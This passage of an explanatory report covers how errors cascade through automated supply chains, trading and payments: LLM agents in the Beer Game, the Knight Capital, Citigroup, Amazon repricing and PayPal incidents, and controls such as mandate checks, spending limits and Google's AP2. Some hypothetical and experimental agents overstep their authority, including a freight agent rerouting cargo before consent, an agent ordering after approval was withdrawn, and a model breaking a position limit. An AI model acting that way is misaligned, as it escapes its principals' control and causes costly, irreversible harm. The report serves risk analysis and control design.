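Var(*q*) = Var(E[*q* | *D*]) + E[Var(*q* | *D*)].

The first term measures how much the average order changes when customer behavior changes. The second measures how much orders still vary when customer behavior is the same. Decision bullwhip is the growth of the second term up the supply chain. Long and colleagues held customer demand at four cases every week to isolate this effect. The agents' orders still varied, especially at the factory and in the later weeks.

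A simplified model in the paper suggests why small inconsistencies matter. Each company aims to hold enough stock for θ weeks of demand and gives the latest order a weight of λ in its forecast. At each step up the chain, the variance grows by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

With θ = 2 and λ = 0.2, Γ is about 1.98, so variance roughly doubles at each step. If every agent's target also varies at random with a variance of 1, the retailer's orders have a variance of at least 2, because an agent that aims too high one week orders too much and then has to correct itself. The minimum at the factory is about 29.

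Very steady forecasts would bring Γ close to 1, but the factory's variance would still be about 8 because all four agents add their own errors. The model allows negative orders and treats the agents' errors as independent, and the researchers don't claim that language models follow its formula. The result still suggests that better demand forecasts can't remove all of the instability.

### Why asking the model again did not help

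A common way to make a language model more reliable is to ask it the same question several times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, but neither made the orders noticeably more stable between games. Taking the median instead gave similar results.

The researchers conclude that the agents lacked a sound ordering policy. The agents overreacted to unfilled orders and didn't account for beer already on its way, as the shop did when it ordered 300 heaters to fill a gap of 100. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share. The vote might also switch between two almost equally common order sizes, and the chain would then amplify the difference.

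As with fraud flags, a second check on a large order helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the first. Another copy of the same model might also fail to count goods in transit, so a simple program that subtracts them from the order would be more useful.

### What a budget and further training achieved

A fixed budget worked better than repeated questions. Long and colleagues limited each agent's total spending and blocked any order that exceeded its remaining budget. This stopped panic buying after an agent ran out of beer. In the 20-week game, it cut Llama 4 Maverick's average cost by 41%, GPT-4o mini's by 39% and GPT-5 mini's by 25%. The budget limited the damage from poor decisions, but GPT-4o mini's average cost was still 36% above the students' mean.

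For Qwen-3 4B, the budget saved only 3% over 20 weeks but 22% over 25. In the longer game, it also cut the cost of the most expensive run by 45% and reduced the standard deviation from 26% of the average to 12%. A company could miss this benefit if it tested the budget only in short trials.

The researchers set the budget at twice total customer demand, which they knew in advance because they had designed the game. A real retailer has to guess demand. If it sets the budget too high, an agent can still place a ruinous order, and if too low, the agent may be unable to buy enough when demand rises. A limit on total spending also doesn't stop an agent from spending most of the money in the first month.

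The second remedy was to train the model for the game. The researchers had one copy of Qwen-3 4B play all four roles under random customer demand, compared the costs of different games and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs. They then tested it on the standard game, in which customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week after that.

Over 25 weeks, the average cost fell by 40%, from $1,585 to $952, and the cost of the most expensive run fell from $2,847 to $1,353. The standard deviation fell from 26% of the average to 13%. No order reached 100 cases, but an order of 90 would still be more than 11 times what customers buy in a week. Adding the budget to the trained model brought only small further gains.

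Training made the results worse when each role had its own model, trained only on that role's costs. In the successful version, all four roles trained the same model, though each decision was still judged by its own role's later costs. Independent companies would therefore have to pool their experience, and they may not want to show suppliers their costs. For most of them, a budget is more practical because it doesn't require shared data or access to the model's internals.

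### Other tests of ordering agents

Two other studies found that language models amplify swings in orders. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the DeepSeek and GPT families in a Beer Game where customers bought a random number of cases, from zero to eight, each week. Order variance increased by 74% to 82% along the chain, depending on the models. A conventional rule that tracked recent demand showed no statistically significant amplification, so a company may not need a language model for routine orders.

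Jiang and colleagues describe their agents as much less erratic than people. The variance of DeepSeek-V3's orders averaged 39, compared with 8,434 for one group of human players. But the median variances were almost the same, at 18.7 and 20.5. A few extreme human players account for most of the gap between the averages, much as a few bad games raised the Georgia Tech students' average cost.

In nine experiments on business decisions, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, similarly found that language models often reproduced people's typical biases but missed the spread and extremes of human behaviour. A company that uses language models to imitate its customers and suppliers in a trial may therefore never see the extreme orders that real buyers occasionally place.

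All five models tested in *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) showed the bullwhip effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite amplified orders the most, even though it had avoided a common bias in a simpler test with one buyer and one sales period. Evidently, a model that makes good single decisions can still order badly in a chain where each decision affects the next. The study compares standard deviations, while the other papers compare variances, so its ratios look smaller. Qwen-2.5-72B's ratio of 13.78, for example, corresponds to a variance ratio of about 190.

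Findings differ on which information agents should share. Jiang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found that orders generally became steadier when agents could see one another's situation. Long and colleagues found that sharing stock data often made the bullwhip effect worse, while sharing current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38% for every model they tested. The studies used different models, instructions and demand patterns, so a retailer can't tell from these results what its own agents need to know. All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may order more steadily.

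### A container diverted to Rotterdam

The Beer Game has only one route, so it can't test an agent that redirects goods in transit. Rerouting a shipment can involve more companies than placing an order, and several of them may have a right to refuse.

Suppose a British retailer has a container of heaters worth £80,000 on a ship to Felixstowe, in eastern England. A freight company's agent has instructions to reduce delays. It learns of a six-day queue at Felixstowe and redirects the container to Rotterdam, from where a lorry and ferry will bring it to England. The new route takes two days instead of six. With assumed prices, the change looks like this:

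| What changes | Extra cost | Whose consent the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Port of delivery | £300 | The retailer, the shipping line and whoever holds the bill of lading, the document that gives its holder the right to claim the cargo |
| Lorry and ferry from Rotterdam | £2,400 | The retailer, if it pays for transport, and the new haulier |
| Lorry from Felixstowe | £200 to cancel, minus the £600 fare | The original haulier, unless the booking allows cancellation |
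| Customs paperwork in Rotterdam | £200 | The retailer, if the agent files in its name, and Dutch customs |
| Insurance | None in this example | The insurer, if the policy covers only the original route |

The diversion costs £2,500 more and saves four days, so it is worthwhile only if each day of delay would cost the retailer more than £625. A delay might cost that much in a cold week when the shelves are empty. If the heaters were going to sit in a warehouse until autumn, the agent would have wasted the extra £2,500. The freight company can't tell which is true from the length of the queue at the port.

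Customs duty could change whether the diversion is worthwhile. If the British rate is 4%, the retailer owes £3,200 whichever port the ship uses. Goods on their way to Britain can normally cross the Netherlands under a transit procedure, which suspends European Union duty as long as someone provides a financial guarantee. But if the agent mistakenly declares the heaters as imports into the Netherlands, the retailer would owe another £2,400 at an assumed EU rate of 3%. The delay would then have to cost more than £1,225 a day to justify the diversion. The heaters might also lose any lower British rate that their country of origin had qualified them for.

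The shipping line's booking system could accept the new port within seconds, while the retailer might take a day to reply and the insurer longer. An agent that treats the first acceptance as approval for the whole plan would act before the retailer and insurer had answered. Until the ship reaches Rotterdam, the agent may still be able to restore the original booking for a small charge. Once the container has been unloaded and the ship has left, even a prompt refusal from the retailer comes too late to keep the heaters on their original route.

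## How errors in prices, trades and payment flows spread within minutes

Software on a stock exchange or a shopping website can complete thousands of transactions before anyone checks them, whereas a freight company that diverts a container by mistake has until the ship docks to correct it. An error in trades or prices can grow because one system repeats it faster than people react, or because other firms' systems act in response to it. The best-documented cases involve conventional software, not AI agents.

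### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 an incomplete software update cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), in which Knight settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, without admitting or denying the findings.

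The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to detect when the customer's whole order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

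In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. The technician copying the code missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The same flag now triggered different code on the eighth server than on the other seven. When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. From 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in another 74.

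Knight's customers had authorised 212 trades of a fixed size, and their authority for each order ended once the router had filled it. Another part of Knight's software detected that the orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router. The hypothetical purchasing agent failed for a similar reason when it kept ordering packaging after its manager had withdrawn approval.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, one of Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that could have warned them of the problem. The emails referred to the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

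Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, in an account for trades that the software couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

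In one attempt to fix the error, engineers made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old Power Peg code then started running on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to many software faults, but Knight did it without knowing which servers were at fault and while still connected to the market. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting first and looking for the cause afterwards would have been far cheaper. It had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect.

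In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and some got better ones.

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. Since 2011 it has required brokers to check orders against pre-trade limits before they reach the exchange. The limits must be reasonably designed to block orders of the wrong size or price, duplicate orders, and any order that would take the firm past a preset amount of its own capital. Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but they hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

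In October 2011, a Knight trading desk left test data in a live system after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The loss could have prompted Knight to ask whether other systems could send orders by mistake, but it fixed that system without asking. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first case under the market access rule.

### Citigroup's mistaken $444 billion order

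On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade, but mistakenly entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of their value. Each unit cost about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. A trading algorithm then carried out what was left of the order, as instructed.

The trader checked the value first, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial markets. The box the trader looked at should have shown the number of units multiplied by the price. But the price data was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and the box showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other boxes on the screen showed the true value.

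A window then opened with 711 warnings, 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, says that 65 of the warnings were about hard limits, which traders can't override. The rest were about soft limits, all of which the trader overrode with one click without reading the whole list. One soft limit covered the value of the entire order, but its warning didn't show the value because of the missing price data. A final window showed a remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

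| What happened to the orders | Number | Value | Could the trader override this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on single orders cancelled them | 58 | $248bn | No |
| The trading system didn't accept them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn | No |
| Controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163bn | No, but a monitoring desk could release them |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled everything | 42 | $24.6bn | No control had stopped them |

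The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes after entering it. That was still 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

A hard limit on the value of the whole order would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and by the time of the incident it was set at $4 billion. The bank added the same limit in London 11 days after the error. A $4 billion limit would still allow an order almost 70 times as large as the one the trader intended. Citigroup also cut the hard limit on each single order from $2 billion to $250 million.

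Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far, but it stopped only eight of the orders. Citigroup had raised the trigger from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and didn't review it until after the mistaken order two years later. HMRC's search period also went unreviewed after it was changed.

The staff responsible for monitoring such errors didn't catch this one. The usual monitoring desk had staff on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about very large orders and passed none on. Its staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team sent its warning email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader had found the mistake alone, on a screen showing the desk's overall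 exposure.

The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them. It also described a 2018 incident in which an exchange rejected both halves of a paired purchase and sale. Staff sent part of the purchase again but didn't see the rejected sale until the market had closed, and the bank lost $2.7 million. The monitoring tool didn't rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them in sequence.

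Citigroup's loss was about a tenth of Knight's, although its mistaken order was much larger. Hard limits blocked more than half of the order's value before trading began, without anyone having to read a message. Warnings to staff achieved almost nothing at either firm. Approval gates for an AI agent could fail in the same way, because a person who clicks through hundreds of routine alerts may also approve a disastrous one. The two British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total, more than it had lost on the trades.

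### Penny prices on Amazon

Fast errors can also hurt small businesses, which have far less money to absorb them. On the evening of 12 December 2014, goods from independent sellers appeared on Amazon's British website for as little as a penny. The sellers used RepricerExpress, a program that automatically adjusts prices to keep them competitive. The fault lasted about an hour, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014).

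Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) describes a self-reinforcing loop of price cuts. Two programs with reasonable instructions are enough to create such a loop. Suppose two shops sell the same £20 toy, and each shop's software sets its price 5% below the other's. The price falls to a penny after about 150 cuts, which takes about 25 minutes at one cut every ten seconds. A minimum price equal to what the shop paid for the toy would end the loop early. The goods that sold for a penny in the case Fortune reported cannot have had a working minimum above that price.

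Each seller had authorised the software to change prices, but presumably none wanted to sell at a penny. The scale of the fault is uncertain. Business Insider India's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* (2014) reports that it affected up to 75 million items and around 2,000 sellers, but the item count comes from Feedvisor, another company that sells repricing software. That would be an average of 37,500 items per seller, which seems high for small shops.

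The sellers bore most of the known losses. Amazon cancelled most of the orders and said it had responded quickly, but many penny orders had already shipped, as Business Insider India's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* reports. The video games retailer Go2Games had shipped goods worth £10,990.78, and Fortune reports losses of up to $30,000. Judith Blackford, who ran a fancy dress company, said Amazon was charging her fees on the penny orders and that she would be bankrupt by the end of January.

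ABC7 reports that Brendan Doherty, the head of RepricerExpress, apologised and said Amazon would not penalise the sellers. But Amazon could cancel only orders it hadn't yet shipped, and the apology didn't compensate sellers for stock already sent to buyers at bargain prices.

### How German banks came to block PayPal

The repricing fault spread partly because sellers' programs reacted to one another's prices. In August 2025 a fault at PayPal also spread to other companies, through the banks that processed its direct debits. A direct debit is a payment a company collects from a customer's bank account with their prior permission. PayPal, which has more than 30 million customers in Germany, collects many of its payments this way.

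PayPal normally screens debits for fraud before it sends them to the banks. Late one week, the screening failed "completely or for the most part", the Süddeutsche Zeitung reported, and PayPal apparently sent every debit on unchecked. heise online's *Paypal* reports that this set off some banks' security systems. The following Monday, those banks blocked all PayPal payments, including legitimate ones. The banks included Bayerische Landesbank, Hessische Landesbank (Helaba) and DZ Bank, which processes payments for Germany's cooperative banks.

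Nobody has published an official reconstruction, but press reports make it possible to sort most of the steps.

| Step | Was it automatic? |
|---|---|
| PayPal's fraud screening stopped working | Yes, this was a technical failure |
| PayPal sent the banks unchecked debits | Almost certainly, since there were millions of them |
| The banks' security systems flagged suspicious debits | Yes |
| Some banks blocked every PayPal debit | Unclear |
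| PayPal treated blocked debits as a lack of money in the customer's account | Apparently |
| Banks and processors worked through the backlog | Partly by hand |

The reports differ on the fourth step. heise online's first article says that security systems raised the alarm and the banks then stopped the payments, so people may have made the decision. heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect*, published later that week, says the banks' anti-fraud systems themselves stopped everything. The delay over the weekend could mean that managers made the decision or that software first processed the debits on Monday. The Association of German Banks said its members had responded in various ways, as Meyer reported for the technology news site The Register.

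In the fifth step, the banks' attempt to contain the first error led to a new one. Banks usually refuse a direct debit because the account is short of money, and PayPal's software seems to have treated these refusals the same way, although the banks were responding to PayPal's own failure. PayPal told customers, who may have had plenty of money, that their balance was negative and that it would try to collect the money again within four working days, with a bank processing fee.

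### How much money the banks stopped

The widely quoted figure of €10 billion for the PayPal payments that German banks halted comes from the Süddeutsche Zeitung, which didn't specify its sources. A banking source told Reuters that the amount was between hundreds of millions and billions of euros, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*.

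KPMG's *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026), a review that does not name PayPal, also gives a figure of more than €10 billion. KPMG uses it for the unchecked debits that reached German banks, while the newspaper used it for the payments the banks blocked. The two amounts would be equal only if the banks had blocked all of those debits, which is unlikely because their responses varied. KPMG also says that all of Germany's large banks briefly stopped the payments, and it cites estimates that the failure affected several hundred thousand customers.

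### Who gained and who lost from the block

The block protected people whose accounts would otherwise have been charged for a fraudster's purchases, but the cost fell mainly on merchants, who didn't receive their money. PayPal accounts for almost 30% of German online sales, so a shop could lose a large part of its income at once. The trade association for online retailers said that merchants would not be reimbursed automatically. PayPal promised to refund all legitimate merchant transactions in full but couldn't say whether merchants would first need to take any action. Otto, a large retailer, temporarily stopped accepting PayPal.

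The banks had good reason to act quickly, because the payers were their customers and the merchants usually banked elsewhere. As with a frozen benefit card, the institution that decided how strict to be bore little of the harm from being too strict.

The harm from such a block depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that PayPal sends 1,000,000 debits of €50 each, and 1% are fraudulent because the screening has failed. Blocking them all prevents €500,000 of fraud but delays 990,000 honest payments. The block does more good than harm if each delay costs merchants and customers less than about 51 cents. A one-day delay probably costs less than that. A one-week delay, during which shops hold back goods and false warnings about negative balances go out, could easily cost more.

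Payments through the savings banks were back to normal by Tuesday morning, according to the savings banks' association in stol.it's *Panne bei PayPal*. Sorting out the affected payments and balances took much longer. Helaba had to check individual payments by hand to avoid booking them twice. heise online's *Paypal disruptions* reports that more than a week after the block, PayPal was still telling customers one by one that it had settled their negative balances.

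Supervisors did not treat the episode as a crisis. Germany's financial regulator said it was in close contact with the institutions. The regulator in Luxembourg, where PayPal has its European base, saw no major disruption that required it to intervene.

### Whether similar AI systems would react alike

The banks' different responses may have limited the damage, since a merchant could still receive money from customers of banks that had kept paying. Some regulators worry that AI will remove this kind of variety. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, warned that many firms could come to rely on the same few models or data sources and so make the same mistake at the same time. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee similarly warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models might take similar positions and then act alike when markets came under stress.

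The mathematics behind this worry is simple. Suppose *n* firms of equal size each misjudge how much to sell, and the standard deviation of each firm's error is σ. If ρ is the correlation between any two firms' errors, the standard deviation of their average error is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If the errors of 100 firms are uncorrelated, they largely cancel out, and the average error is a tenth as large as a single firm's. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 55% as large, and adding more firms hardly reduces it. A model that makes fewer mistakes than people could therefore still make the market less stable if many firms used it and its remaining mistakes coincided.

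A fall in price can then cause further falls. If software responds to every 1% fall by selling enough to lower the price another *k*%, an initial fall of 1% becomes a fall of about 1/(1 − *k*)%. With *k* at 0.5 the price falls by 2%, and with *k* at 0.9 it falls by 10%. *k* is higher when several firms' systems sell at the same moment. This resembles the bullwhip effect, except that the reaction takes seconds instead of weeks.

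There is evidence that different language models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A retailer or bank that switches supplier for variety may therefore gain less than it expects. But the models were answering test questions, and a trading system's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its data and the firm's existing positions.

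The supply chain experiments suggest the same. Every model that Zhao and colleagues tested amplified swings in orders, so replacing one with another would have changed how much the swings grew, but they would still have grown. And if language models fail to reproduce the extremes of human behaviour, a market of them could lack the unusual participants who buy when everyone else is selling.

Other results weaken the argument. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a laboratory test of whether traders follow the crowd. The models relied more on their own information than people had, although instructions to maximise profit could lead them to follow the crowd. In the Beer Game, even copies of the same model behaved differently from one game to the next. GPT-5.4 also kept to a position limit that its smaller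 version usually broke.

These experiments measure similarity under calm, artificial conditions, while the regulators' warning is about a crisis. Shared software is a more immediate cause of simultaneous errors than similar reasoning. Around 2,000 Amazon sellers were exposed to the same fault because they used the same repricing program, and their prices would have fallen together even if each had carefully chosen its own strategy. Firms that rent the same AI model could be similarly exposed to a faulty update.

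### Trading halts and what payments lack

Stock markets already have defences against sudden mass selling. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. Falls on four days in March 2020 triggered the 7% halt. Exchanges also pause trading in single shares that move too fast, and brokers must apply their own pre-trade limits. These measures apply whether a person or an AI system is selling, so they don't depend on anyone predicting how the AI will behave.

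Market-wide trading halts are designed for a general collapse and may miss one firm's error, even a very expensive one. Knight was buying some shares and selling others, so its trades partly cancelled out in any broad index. The fall after Citigroup's order was about 4%, too small to trigger even the first level of the American halt, and European exchanges pause individual shares but have no joint halt of the American kind. Pre-trade limits are better suited to stopping a single firm's error, provided the firm has connected them to the software that sends the orders.

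Payments have no obvious equivalent of the market-wide halt. An exchange can watch share prices for signs of trouble, but payments have no market price to watch. No single venue handles all payments either. Each German bank had to decide from its own data whether PayPal's debits were safe, without knowing how the others would respond.

Halting payments also has different effects from halting trading. Most investors can wait 15 minutes to sell a share, and everyone in the market stops at once. A merchant who has already sent the goods cannot take them back while the bank investigates, and staff go without wages if their employer's payments stop on payday. A trading halt, like a hold, has a set end, but merchants waiting for money from PayPal had no set date for receiving it.

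Under European rules, customers can generally have a direct debit refunded within eight weeks without giving a reason, a protection that share trades usually lack. German banks could therefore have let more of the suspicious debits through and returned the money later, although some victims might not have noticed the theft in time. Instant transfers don't carry this refund right. They reach the other account within ten seconds, and euro-area banks have had to offer them since October 2025. If an AI agent sends one by mistake, getting the money back may depend on the recipient agreeing to return it.

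Payments have a closer equivalent to pre-trade limits than to market halts. PayPal could have made its system hold every debit whenever fraud screening was unavailable, just as Knight could have made its router stop at the account's limit. Merchants would still have been paid late, but PayPal could have screened the debits once its system recovered and sent the good ones, which the banks would have had no reason to block. A bank can likewise cap the value of the debits it accepts from one company in an hour and hold only the excess for review. It would have to set the cap high enough for the days before Christmas, when a genuine surge in shopping looks much like a fault.

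## Controls that bound what a system can do

An organisation can cap the loss from a fault that it has not foreseen. Suppose an agent starts paying the wrong accounts 20 times a minute, at £400 a time, and someone stops it after 45 minutes. The company's exposure, meaning the most it can lose, is

exposure = actions per minute × value per action × minutes until the system stops × share of the money the company can't recover.

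If the company recovers nothing, this comes to 20 × £400 × 45 × 1 = £360,000. A hard limit of £10,000 a day would block the agent after 25 payments, or 75 seconds, whatever the model did. Changing one term at a time gives these results:

| Change | Exposure |
|---|---|
| None | £360,000 |
| Limit of £100 per payment | £90,000 |
| The company can recover 80% of the money | £72,000 |
| Someone stops the agent after 5 minutes | £40,000 |
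| Limit of two payments a minute | £36,000 |
| Total limit of £10,000 a day | £10,000 |

Because the terms multiply, modest controls can work well together. Two payments a minute for five minutes expose only £4,000.

The formula assumes every payment is wrong, so it gives the worst-case loss rather than the average. When a system freezes someone's benefits, the value per action is the harm to that person, which may never appear in the institution's accounts.

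Checking that a system has authority to act, and giving it credentials that allow only the actions it needs, can stop some wrong actions before they cause a loss. Limits and a staged rollout reduce the number and value of the actions it can take. Holds increase the share of that value the company can recover, and kill switches shorten the time a faulty system keeps acting.

### Checking the mandate at the moment of payment

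A program outside the agent can check each payment against the mandate in four steps.

1. The agent proposes a payment in a fixed form, such as £400 to a particular account for a particular invoice.
2. The separate program looks up the mandate now in force. It checks the amount, the recipient, the end date and any approval the payment needs.
3. If the payment passes, the program issues an approval for exactly those details. The approval works once and soon expires.
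4. The payment system compares the approval with the payment it is about to make, refuses any mismatch and marks the approval as used.

The last step matters because details can change after the check. In the simulated test by Gong and colleagues, 20 violations got past the checks in the agent's own software, including payments whose recipient changed after the check and reuse of an old approval. Those checks did catch excessive amounts, wrong assets, expired mandates and missing approvals. The separate program accepted all eight legitimate requests, but eight is too few to show how often it would block legitimate ones.

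An approval can go out of date while a payment waits in a queue. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading order that a firm approves under version 41 of an agent's authority. The firm's system then lowers the agent's trading limit in response to new evidence, which creates version 42. Software that checks only the approval would still send the order. Shajari's design compares the version numbers just before the order would go out and rejects it because they differ. The tests used a simulated broker in a single trading set-up, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how it would perform in a bank.

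The check depends on complete and accurate records. It can't detect that an approval was withdrawn if nobody recorded the withdrawal, or that a correctly formatted invoice is false. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) adds that rules written by the company alone may determine what an agent can access, but not the authority under which it acts. For example, the freight company could have written a flawless mandate for its agent to change a container's port, even though the company had no right to make that change.

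The checking program can also fail. Gong and colleagues propose that the system then refuse payments until the program recovers, and that the company plan a manual payment process in advance. Without one, staff under pressure to pay suppliers may invent a way around the check.

### Narrow credentials that expire

If the check on an agent's authority fails, its credentials determine how much damage it can do. For example, an agent that can't log in to the payroll system can't pay wages to the wrong person.

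Operators can limit how an agent uses a credential by keeping the credential hidden from it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys designs in which an intermediary holds the password. The agent sends a request, and the intermediary checks it and carries it out. Because the agent never sees the password, it can't use it for anything else.

Other designs give the agent a token whose permissions its holder can narrow but not widen. An agent with permission to spend £1,000 could give a helper agent permission to spend £50 with one supplier, and the helper couldn't raise that limit.

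An expiry date limits how long a system can use a permission that someone forgot to revoke. The agent that ordered packaging the day after its manager withdrew approval would have had to stop if its login had expired every evening and only a person could renew it. Automatic renewal by software would remove this limit.

Zhou and Zhang argue that tests should count the unauthorised actions an agent could still take, as well as those it took. An agent with a dangerous permission may make no wrong payments in 1,000 trials simply because no trial gave it a reason to use that permission. Even with a narrow credential, an agent can still misuse the permissions it needs, for instance by refunding the wrong customer.

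### Limits per payment and in total

A limit on each payment prevents a single very large error, but the advertising agent that made many small purchases also needed a limit on its total spending.

A limit on total spending is harder to enforce than a limit on each payment. Suppose two copies of an agent share a budget of £10,000 and have spent £9,700. Both request a £250 payment at the same moment, both requests pass because £300 is left, and the company ends up £200 over its limit. To prevent this, the program has to set aside the money for one payment before it checks the next. It can release the money if the payment fails.

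If the bank's confirmation never arrives, the payment may still have gone through, and an agent that tries again could pay the supplier twice. Using the same reference number for both attempts lets the bank recognise the second as a repeat.

A daily limit also resets each morning. An error that uses up £10,000 a day for 30 days costs £300,000, almost as much as the 45-minute fault. A company therefore also needs weekly or monthly limits, or a rule that an agent which hits its limit stays blocked until someone has looked into why.

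A strict limit on total spending can leave honest suppliers unpaid. The software vendor Dakota warns in its documentation that a customer may schedule an over-budget payment and find out only days later, when the system refuses it on its due date. Dakota therefore lets customers see the remaining budget for each recipient and for the agent as a whole before they schedule anything.

The Beer Game experiment with fixed budgets measured the benefit of a total limit, but only in a simulation.

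### Buying trainers with Google's payment protocol

A company's internal limits don't help a shop or card provider that receives an order from somebody else's agent. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 so that these businesses could check an agent's mandate themselves. A second version, in April 2026, added support for purchases an agent makes while its user is away.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example in which an agent buys a pair of gold trainers for $199. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps:

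1. The user tells the agent what she wants. The agent drafts her conditions, which in the example are one pair of a particular shoe in size 9, from one named shop, for at most $200.
2. A secure screen shows her the conditions, and she confirms them, for instance with a fingerprint. This creates two signed "open" mandates, one covering the goods and the other the payment. Only this agent can use them, and they expire after an hour.
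3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a description of it that includes the $199 price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that exact basket. Both contain a code computed from the shop's description, so any change to the basket would break the match.
5. The company that holds her card details compares the payment with her conditions and issues a token for it.
6. The shop checks the basket against her conditions, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket.
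7. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

If the user is still there when the basket is ready, she approves the basket itself. A shop that can't tell whether an order meets her conditions can refuse to complete it until she comes back to decide.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires every company to run these checks in ordinary code with fixed rules, even if it uses a language model for everything else, so the agent can't get past them by persuasion. The screen in step 2 may not use a language model at all.

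The protocol still leaves a lot to the companies that adopt it. Its rules bar an agent from using an open mandate for a second basket unless the first attempt has failed, but a faulty agent might do so anyway. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats rejecting reused mandates as a duty of the businesses that receive them.

Confusion over units could also make the price cap ineffective. The documentation defines the payment limit in cents, so the $200 cap appears as 20,000, but another of its examples gives a limit of 100.50, and the total budget seems to be in whole dollars. A program that read 20,000 as dollars would allow a payment a hundred times the cap.

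The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a common format for orders between shops and agents. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, AP2 becomes active only if the shop and the agent's platform both declare support.

### How the Visa and Mastercard schemes compare

According to *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent all confirm at the checkout which agent is buying and that its user has authorised it. AP2 covers this too, and also specifies how a shop compares the contents of the basket with the user's conditions.

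Agent Pay gives the agent a payment token and requires a separate authorisation for every payment. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues consider this a poor fit for tasks that involve many tiny payments. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised, according to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

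On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards for secure logins, announced that it would write common rules for agent payments. Google has donated AP2 to the alliance and Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group writing the rules.

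There is little public evidence on how well these controls work for shoppers. When Aviv and colleagues examined AP2 in August 2026, they found no complete public system to test and had to build their own.

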